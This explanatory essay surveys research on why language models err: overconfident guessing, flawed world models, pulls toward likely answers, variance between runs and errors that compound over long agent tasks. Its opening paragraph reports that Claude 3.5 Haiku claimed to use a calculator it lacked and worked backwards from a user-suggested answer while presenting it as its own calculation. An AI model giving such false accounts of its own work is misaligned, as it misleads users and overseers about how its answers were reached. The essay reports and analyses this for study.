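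Asking a model how it reached an answer is less reliable still. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. They found no trace of a real calculation in its internal activity, though their method could have missed one. They called the reply "bullshitting" in Frankfurt's sense, meaning that it was made without regard for the truth. When the user suggested a final answer, the model worked backwards from it to find an intermediate value that would lead to it, then presented that value as if it had calculated it normally.

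Models guess too often even when a prompt explains the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues added scoring rules to the SimpleQA questions, and the four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But when a wrong answer lost the equivalent of three or nine points and a right one earned one point, all four had negative scores without the consistency check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. With a three-point penalty, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

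## Why can a model solve hard problems and fail simple ones?

Guessing explains errors about facts a model doesn't know, but models also fail when they have all the facts they need. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the user would then arrive without the car.

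Systems of the same kind can do very hard mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open research problem at the first attempt. Few people with that ability would make a mistake as simple as leaving the car at home.

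Part of the explanation is that training rewards correct outputs on typical inputs, and many different internal rules can produce those outputs. Some of these rules fail on inputs that look easy to a person.

### How an empty rule can score 99%

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a variant of Connect 4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. A program could ignore the game and pick a column at random every time. If each column holds 1,000 discs, every move it could make would be legal in about 99.3% of possible positions, because no column is full in those positions.

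This program would therefore score more than 99% on a test that checks only whether the next move is legal, even though it keeps no record of the board. It makes illegal moves only late in the game, when columns begin to fill. A better test has to check whole sequences of moves that are legal from one position and illegal from another.

### Learning Manhattan from directions

Vafa and colleagues applied this idea to transformers that they trained from scratch on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW". The models learned to predict the next direction without being given a map.

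They built three sets of routes from the start and end points of real taxi rides and from random sampling. One set contained shortest paths, another had shortest paths calculated after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third had random walks. The models were small and only predicted directions. The best model for shortest paths had 89 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the best models for the other two sets each had 1.5 billion.

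By the usual measures all three did very well. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-paths model really were the shortest. Vafa and colleagues then added two measures:

- **Compression:** two different routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. The score falls whenever the model accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after the other.
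- **Distinction:** two routes that end in different places should allow different continuations. Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces.

They also tested detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue from there. A complete map would score 1 on both measures and 100% on every detour test.

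| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Detour chance 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

When each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, the shortest-paths model failed on almost a third of its routes, probably partly because its training data had no examples of a taxi recovering from a wrong turn. The random-walks model, trained on routes that wandered all over the map, handled detours far better, though it still failed the compression test half the time.

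Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walks model's routes. They had the model generate routes for 6,400 pairs of places and added streets wherever the directions required them. The resulting map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

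The taxi models are far simpler than a chatbot, but a smaller test on general-purpose models gave a similar result. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle in the test when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But its compression score was only 0.21, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about what could follow from them.

### A good map and a poor sense of place

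In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found evidence that the random-walks model had learned Manhattan's layout, despite the incoherent street map. The model's internal activity had a distinct pattern for nearly every intersection, and they could read the taxi's current position from these patterns with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The patterns also encoded which streets connect. Given an intersection and a move, a simple classifier identified the correct next intersection 89% of the time, including at intersections it had not seen in its own training.

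The model also used these patterns to choose turns. In 200 test scenes, Beckmann and colleagues replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for an intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the turn that would have been correct from that intersection 93% of the time, up from 0% before the change.

They traced the illegal turns to how the model tracks its position. It has to fit patterns for about 4,500 intersections into far fewer dimensions, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak and there is noise, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not at its true position. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so most of these mix-ups are harmless, which may explain why legal-turn scores are so high.

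The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of cases resembling the training data and 5.4% of cases in the test that produced the strange map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

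This only partly changes how the 2024 result should be read. Compression stayed well below 1 even with the stronger signal. In the models trained on shortest paths, positions could be read reliably for only 13% to 17% of intersections under the new analysis, so those models' maps do seem to have been poor.

A model's design matters, as does its training data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers to the taxi models improved them greatly, while making each layer wider barely helped. Beckmann and colleagues tested a deep, narrow model with about a seventeenth as many parameters as the original, and it completed 96.7% of rides without an illegal turn.

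### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict accurately using a rule that is correct but not the one its designers hoped for. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also governs falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn Newton's law of gravity.

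Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each represented as a list of positions. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet. They reasoned that a model already relying on Newton's law would learn to do this from a few examples and apply it correctly to new cases.

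The model's force predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity. A program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers found a different law in the predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the formula used the cosine of the cosine of a mass and left out distance. The task was feasible, because the same program recovered Newton's law all five times from the output of a simple predictor that was given the true masses and distances.

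Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text surely contains Newton's law. Each received a planet's positions and ten known values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining 440. Most of the results were poor. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the models may have known the law but failed to recognise the problem. In that case, they would still have failed to apply a law they could have stated on request.

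Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found part of the reason in how the original model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two random words. The model never fully learned which bins were close together, so it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

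Liu and colleagues therefore fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, its internal state encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. Newton's law requires only two positions, since they determine the planet's speed and direction.

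The model with the longer history predicted more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points evens out the noise. So a developer who selects for predictive accuracy would end up with a model that follows Kepler's rule. The setting was simpler than the original, with one planet and a fixed sun. Being able to read the force from a model's state also doesn't prove that the model would use it on a new problem. But the work shows that the earlier failure is not a general limit of transformers.

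### The pull of likely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that the likelihood of a text affects how well language models perform, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. One such task was decoding a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

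The cipher's rule is the same for every message, so a short program would decode them all correctly. GPT-4's result is what one would expect from a system that decodes imperfectly and then shifts its answer towards familiar wording. This shift corrects errors when the true message is ordinary but introduces errors when it is unusual. A follow-up study found a weaker version of the same effect in o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

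Hu and colleagues looked for a similar effect in newer models using a question set called TrapQA. In its larger part, each of the 2,925 questions gives a short biography that fits two similar scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. The model has to choose between them. In a simplified example, the text describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, and the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. The answer is Fermi, but the mention of relativity favours Einstein.

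To find out whether an error came from missing knowledge, the researchers asked two separate probe questions. One tested whether the model knew the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist, and the other tested whether it knew the matching fact about the right one. They also repeated the main questions with both scientists' profiles in the prompt. The models could not search the web.

| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong, profiles supplied | Wrong when both probes were right | Share of errors with both probes right |
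|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.1% | 0% | 2.6% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 58% |
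| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 6.2% | 53% |

The last column shows that in six of the eight rows, the model could supply both relevant facts in more than half of the cases it got wrong. Every model did worse when it failed a probe, so missing knowledge still mattered. More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 only slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini helped write the questions, which may have inflated its scores.

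The other part of TrapQA has 500 everyday choices like the one about the car wash, in which the prompt itself contains the decisive detail. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user can either bring the tractor or walk over without it. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model chose wrongly on 36.4% of these questions, Claude on 16.2%, GPT on 8.8% and Gemini on 3.6%. Some of the official answers are debatable. In one question, payroll scans receipts and a toll agency needs the original for a refund. A model that chooses to hand payroll the original is marked wrong, though payroll could scan it and give it back.

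Hu and colleagues explain these errors by how often associations occur in training text. In their mathematical model, the odds of the tempting answer against the right one are roughly

(frequency of the tempting association ÷ frequency of the right one) × (how strongly each association suggests its answer)

The formula assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the odds between the two. The result depends mostly on this assumption, so it does not explain why the decisive detail has so little effect, which is the question here. The theorem describes what happens when a model ignores the detail, but it does not predict how often models will ignore it.

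Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, as was the case in 61% of the questions, so the models weren't simply picking the more famous person. GPT-5.2 with high thinking had an error rate of 8.2% on those questions and 13.5% on the rest. The researchers suspect that narrower associations cause the errors, such as one between a person and a particular prize, but they can't count these because the developers don't publish their training data.

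Repeated sampling would catch few of these errors. In a test on a small Llama model, Hu and colleagues checked how well semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement between repeated answers, separated wrong choices from right ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A checker that compared each answer with both scientists' profiles scored 0.99.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

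A student who can define a concept usually understands it, and exams rely on this. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that we can't safely infer the same of language models. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, though it recognised this when asked about the result.

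Mancoridis and colleagues start from how people misunderstand concepts. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write every haiku that way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. If a model passes the keystone and still gets other uses of the concept wrong, they call its understanding a "potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

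They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using definitions as the keystone. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how the models used the concepts they had defined correctly:

- When models had to produce an example, 40% of their attempts were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 23%, and Qwen2-VL worst, with 62%.
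- When they had to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, 40% were also wrong.
- When they had to judge whether an example fitted, the published rate is 55%. This figure is easy to misread, because the researchers doubled it so that random guessing would score 100%. The models' judgements were wrong about 27.5% of the time.

These results are good evidence that a correct definition from such a model is a poor guide to whether it will use the concept correctly. They are weaker evidence that the models' understanding is unlike a person's. That claim assumes that people who can define a concept can also apply it, which Mancoridis and colleagues treat as true by definition. But many teachers have met students who can define a sunk cost and still let one influence their decisions. Comparing the models with people who gave equally good definitions would show how large the difference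 is.

Some of the tasks are also difficult for other reasons. Rhyme depends on sound, and a model receives tokens that don't directly show a word's pronunciation or its letters. Whether a Reddit post displays a psychological bias is partly a matter of judgement, even for the experts who supplied the labels. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates shouldn't be applied to models from late 2026.

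### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

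The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, which the Apple team called a "complete accuracy collapse". The team also found that the models wrote less reasoning as they approached that size, although they had room for more, and that giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in another puzzle, River Crossing.

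Critics replied within days. Alex Lawsen pointed out that the test required models to write out every move, and the longest solutions would not fit within their output limits. When he asked instead for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, models wrote correct programs. He also noted that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs of people when the boat holds three. The Apple team had included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures.

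The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for those cases. The objection about output limits explains less, because accuracy had already dropped on puzzles whose solutions would fit within the limits. Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Reasoning models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which needs only 255 moves, even when they could work through it in stages. They did very well on solvable River Crossing puzzles, including some with more than 100 pairs.

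In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. They gave each move to a separate call to the model and let several calls vote. The model was small and had no special training in reasoning, so models can clearly do the individual steps. The difficulty lies in carrying out a long procedure reliably in one go.

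Writing a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi is in one respect a better achievement than listing the moves, since the program works for any number of discs. Failing to carry out the same steps by hand is a real limitation, but it doesn't show that the model's reasoning is an illusion, because most people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs.

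### Evidence of more than surface matching

Lindsey and colleagues found intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity, which suggests that the model does more than match surface patterns. They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active and strengthened those for Austin, the correct answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

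Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes related work by Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University, which used prompts such as one asking for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Models readily identified Stevie Wonder as the singer in their early layers. When they did so too late, however, too few layers remained to find his mother, and the answer was wrong despite the correct first step. A larger model didn't necessarily solve this, because it tended to use the first half of its layers for the first fact, however many layers it had.

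In another study, Charles Jin at MIT trained a language model on programs that steer a simulated robot. By about three-quarters of the way through training, it wrote correct programs for more than 90% of prompts. Jin could also read the robot's position and direction from the model's internal state. The measuring tool might have been calculating these itself, so he gave the robot's commands altered meanings and tried to read the positions they would then produce. This failed, which suggests that the model was tracking the robot using the commands' real meanings.

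The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to dismiss than any of these small experiments. A model can't copy the solution to an open problem from its training text, because nobody has written one. It may still rely on familiar patterns to combine known techniques, as mathematicians often do. John Pavlus, who wrote the *Quanta* essay, considers the question of how models solve such problems far from settled.

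The philosopher Ben Levinstein argues that language models build partial models of how some things work, which operate alongside shallower shortcuts. This fits the evidence better than either extreme. It would also explain why difficulty for a person is a poor guide to difficulty for a model. An olympiad problem leads a reasoning model to write pages of intermediate steps, and each step gives it another pass through its layers. The car wash question looks like thousands of others about short distances, so a model may use the shortcut and answer at once. Claude improved a lot on the scientist questions with more thinking, which supports this explanation, but Gemini's results don't.

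### What a failure on a simple item shows

One wrong answer refutes the claim that a model applies a rule to every input. A model that recommends walking to the car wash doesn't always check whether a plan achieves its purpose, however well it does elsewhere. Its grasp of that rule is an approximation, in the sense used earlier.

A wrong answer is poor evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the knowledge it needed in 61% of its errors on the scientist questions at the low setting. One can test for missing knowledge by asking for the fact separately, or by putting it in the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. A single wrong answer can also be a fluke that disappears on the next run.

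One failure also doesn't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Researchers wrote the TrapQA questions to contain a trap, so the error rates apply only to similar questions. In the detour tests, researchers likewise sent taxis where training routes rarely went.

Models acquire abilities in a different order from people. Human abilities tend to come in a familiar order, so it is reasonable not to hire someone for a job involving advanced mathematics if they cannot work out how to get a car washed. People tend to judge models the same way, but a model's answer to a question about a car wash is a poor guide to whether its proof is correct, and vice versa.

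## Why do answers vary, and how do errors add up over long tasks?

A language model's wrong answer may disappear when someone asks again, or it may come back every time. The difference matters most when an agent takes hundreds of steps, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software usually samples each token at random. A developer can turn off random sampling by having the software always pick the most likely token, but replies may still differ between runs because of rounding.

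Computers round numbers as they add them, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, the result rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes many people's requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions inside the model. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The rest of the reply builds on that token, so it can change too.

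Two servers may also run different copies of a model. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, by deleting some of its weights or storing them less precisely. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, compressed or damaged eight models in seven ways and recorded which abilities each one lost first. They found that compression can leave the average score almost unchanged while some abilities decline sharply. The models tended to lose facts with rare answers before facts with common ones. A user who asks about obscure subjects may therefore notice a difference between two copies that score about equally well on a test.

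A model's answer can change with the wording of a prompt because its probabilities depend on every token, including tokens that make no difference to a person. In the seating puzzles, for example, GPT-4 often gave different answers to sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements. Earlier conversation can also change the answer, because the software feeds the whole exchange back into the model for each new reply. The model's own earlier mistakes therefore become part of its input.

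Studies often measure several of these sources of variation together. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran each multiple-choice question 30 times, sampling three answers for each of ten randomly chosen sets of worked examples in the prompt. The spread in answers reflects both the sampling and the changed examples, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Two models that score 90%

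Suppose two models each average 90% on the same ten tasks. The erratic model solves each task with probability 0.9, independently on each run. The consistent model always solves the same nine tasks and never solves the tenth.

| | Erratic model | Consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved in all of eight runs | 43% | 90% |
| Tasks solved at least once in eight runs | almost 100% | 90% |
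| Tasks solved by a majority of three runs | 97% | 90% |

The 43% is 0.9⁸. Someone who needs the same task done correctly every day would prefer the consistent model, unless it is the tenth task. Someone who can recognise a correct answer would prefer the erratic model, because a few more attempts will almost certainly produce one.

Real models fall between these extremes. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six runs on only about 1.6% of the tasks. So most of the variation in its results came from differences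 between tasks, though chance still decided many of the results.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues separate consistent errors from random ones with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual results around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence."

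For the two imaginary models, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the correct result is always 1. The erratic model averages 0.9 on every task, which gives a bias of 0.1 and a squared bias of 0.01. Its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1 and its error-incoherence is 0.09 / 0.1 = 90%. The consistent model also has an average error of 0.1, but all of it comes from bias on the tenth task, so its error-incoherence is zero.

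Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, coding and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty alone could have produced this pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers also split runs of the same question at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

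Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, although this last trend was noisy.

A model can become more accurate even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. For example, suppose its squared bias falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and its variance falls from 0.10 to 0.06. Its total error falls from 0.30 to 0.11, but the share due to variance rises from a third to more than half.

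How much combining several runs helps depends on the split between bias and variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over more runs, the variance fell in proportion to the number of runs and the bias stayed the same. Averaging nine runs would cut the erratic model's variance from 0.09 to 0.01 but would not help the consistent model.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced systems' failures at complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction goes well beyond the data, which come from 2025 models and mostly from tasks with a clear right answer. The researchers acknowledge that a badly chosen training objective would produce bias, which could come to account for most of the error as models improve.

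### When does a line of reasoning go wrong?

A model that writes out its reasoning might settle on a wrong approach early or remain unsure until the end. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) call these committed failure and persistent uncertainty, and they looked for signs of each in the token probabilities.

The researchers had each model answer every question once. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the token probabilities whether the final answer would be wrong. The classifier first used only the opening 128 tokens of the reasoning, then longer openings of up to 2,048 tokens, and finally the whole text. The researchers classed failures as committed if an opening predicted them better than the whole text did, and as persistent uncertainty if the whole text predicted them best.

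Of 23 pairings of a model with a question set, 14 showed committed failure and nine showed persistent uncertainty. The same model can show either pattern, depending on the question set. GPT-OSS-20B showed committed failure on two of its four sets and persistent uncertainty on the other two.

The distinction is plausible, but this evidence for it is fairly weak. Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases. However, 14 of those 20 are the committed cases, which satisfy the prediction by definition, since cases were classed as committed when an opening scored better. The opening's advantage was also small, averaging 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

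Thoria and colleagues found that agreement between repeated runs was a better warning of failure than the token probabilities of a single run, scoring about 0.78 against about 0.42 on the same scale. They tested only three models on one set of science questions, with 15 runs per question. Agreement scored higher for all three models, including the one whose failures they had classed as committed. They expect repeated sampling to miss committed failures because the model would give the same wrong answer each time. Given these results, though, a model that settles on an approach early in one run may settle on a different one in the next, so committed failures aren't necessarily systematic errors.

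### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any error ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the probability of getting the first two right is *p* × *p*, and the probability of getting them all right is

success = *pⁿ*

To find how long a task the model can complete with a success rate *s*, set *pⁿ* equal to *s* and take logarithms:

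*n* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

When *p* is close to 1, ln *p* is approximately minus the error rate per step. For a success rate of 50%, *n* is therefore about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate tenfold lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at that success rate.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
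|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | about 69 | about 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 690 | about 220 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,900 | about 2,200 | 100 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it raises the success rate on a 300-step job from 5% to 74%. A small, steady gain can therefore look like a sudden leap to someone who watches only long tasks.

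The computer scientist Yann LeCun used this kind of reasoning in 2023 to argue that models that write one token after another are "doomed", since *pⁿ* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to argue that each time developers halve the error per step, the model can complete tasks twice as long, even though each halving adds less to per-step accuracy than the one before.

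### Errors in a long running total

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure comes from carrying out the steps.

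Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But by the fifteenth turn, the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would still have made no mistakes in 86% of runs at that point. The models in the test answered without writing out any reasoning, and their accuracy declined as the turns went on.

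The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in the way it has gone so far, and a text full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another one.

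Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering didn't show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because their training rewards correct results instead of likely continuations, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation. Removing the earlier turns also helped the models that didn't reason.

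Self-conditioning can't explain why a model makes its first mistake. It matters mainly in tasks where an agent could still recover from an error, because each mistake makes recovery less likely.

In another test, the models received many words at once and had to return the total in a single reply. The table shows the largest number of words at which each reasoning model succeeded at least 80% of the time. The last column applies the formula to that number.

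| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, though by this estimate their accuracy per step differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond six words. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and adding numbers is much simpler than real work, so the figures are better evidence of how errors accumulate than of what current agents can do.

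### Testing the formula on METR's time horizons

METR has tested agents on more realistic tasks. It asks software engineers and other specialists to complete each task and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

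In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. This is the *pⁿ* formula with minutes in place of steps. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon *h* is the half-life:

success on a task of length *t* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

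The success rate is 80% when *t* is 0.32 times *h*, so the 80% time horizon should always be about a third of the 50% one.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. A constant failure rate would make its 80% time horizon about 0.32 times as long, or at least five hours. According to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, the 80% horizon is just over three hours, so the ratio is at most about 0.19. Mythos Preview therefore fails more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from its 50% time horizon.

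Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, has since given up the constant rate. He was persuaded by an analysis in which Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

success = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

Here λ sets the time scale and *k* sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6. With *k* = 0.6, the 80% time horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is compatible with the figures for Mythos Preview.

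A falling failure rate can appear because some tasks are harder than others of the same length, even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, but its half-life is 4 hours on half of the tasks and 64 hours on the other half. Its 50% time horizon over the whole set is about 12 hours and its 80% time horizon about 2.7 hours, a ratio of only 0.22. On many tasks, GPT-5 succeeded either every time or never, which suggests that such differences between tasks are large.

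Estimates of how long a task agents can complete with high reliability depend heavily on the choice of curve. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% time horizon only a twentieth as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't show anything about reliable performance. The 80% figures address part of his objection, but many jobs need far higher reliability, and the data are too sparse to show how long a task agents can handle at that level.

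### How far to trust the time horizons

The figures for Mythos Preview are rough. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using, because the best models failed too few of them. It had already met this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate was about 12 hours. The confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). An 80% time horizon also comes from the fitted curve, so the ratio of 0.19 depends partly on the curve shape METR assumed.

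The choice of tasks affects the estimates too. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is another reason a formula with a fixed risk per human minute fits poorly.

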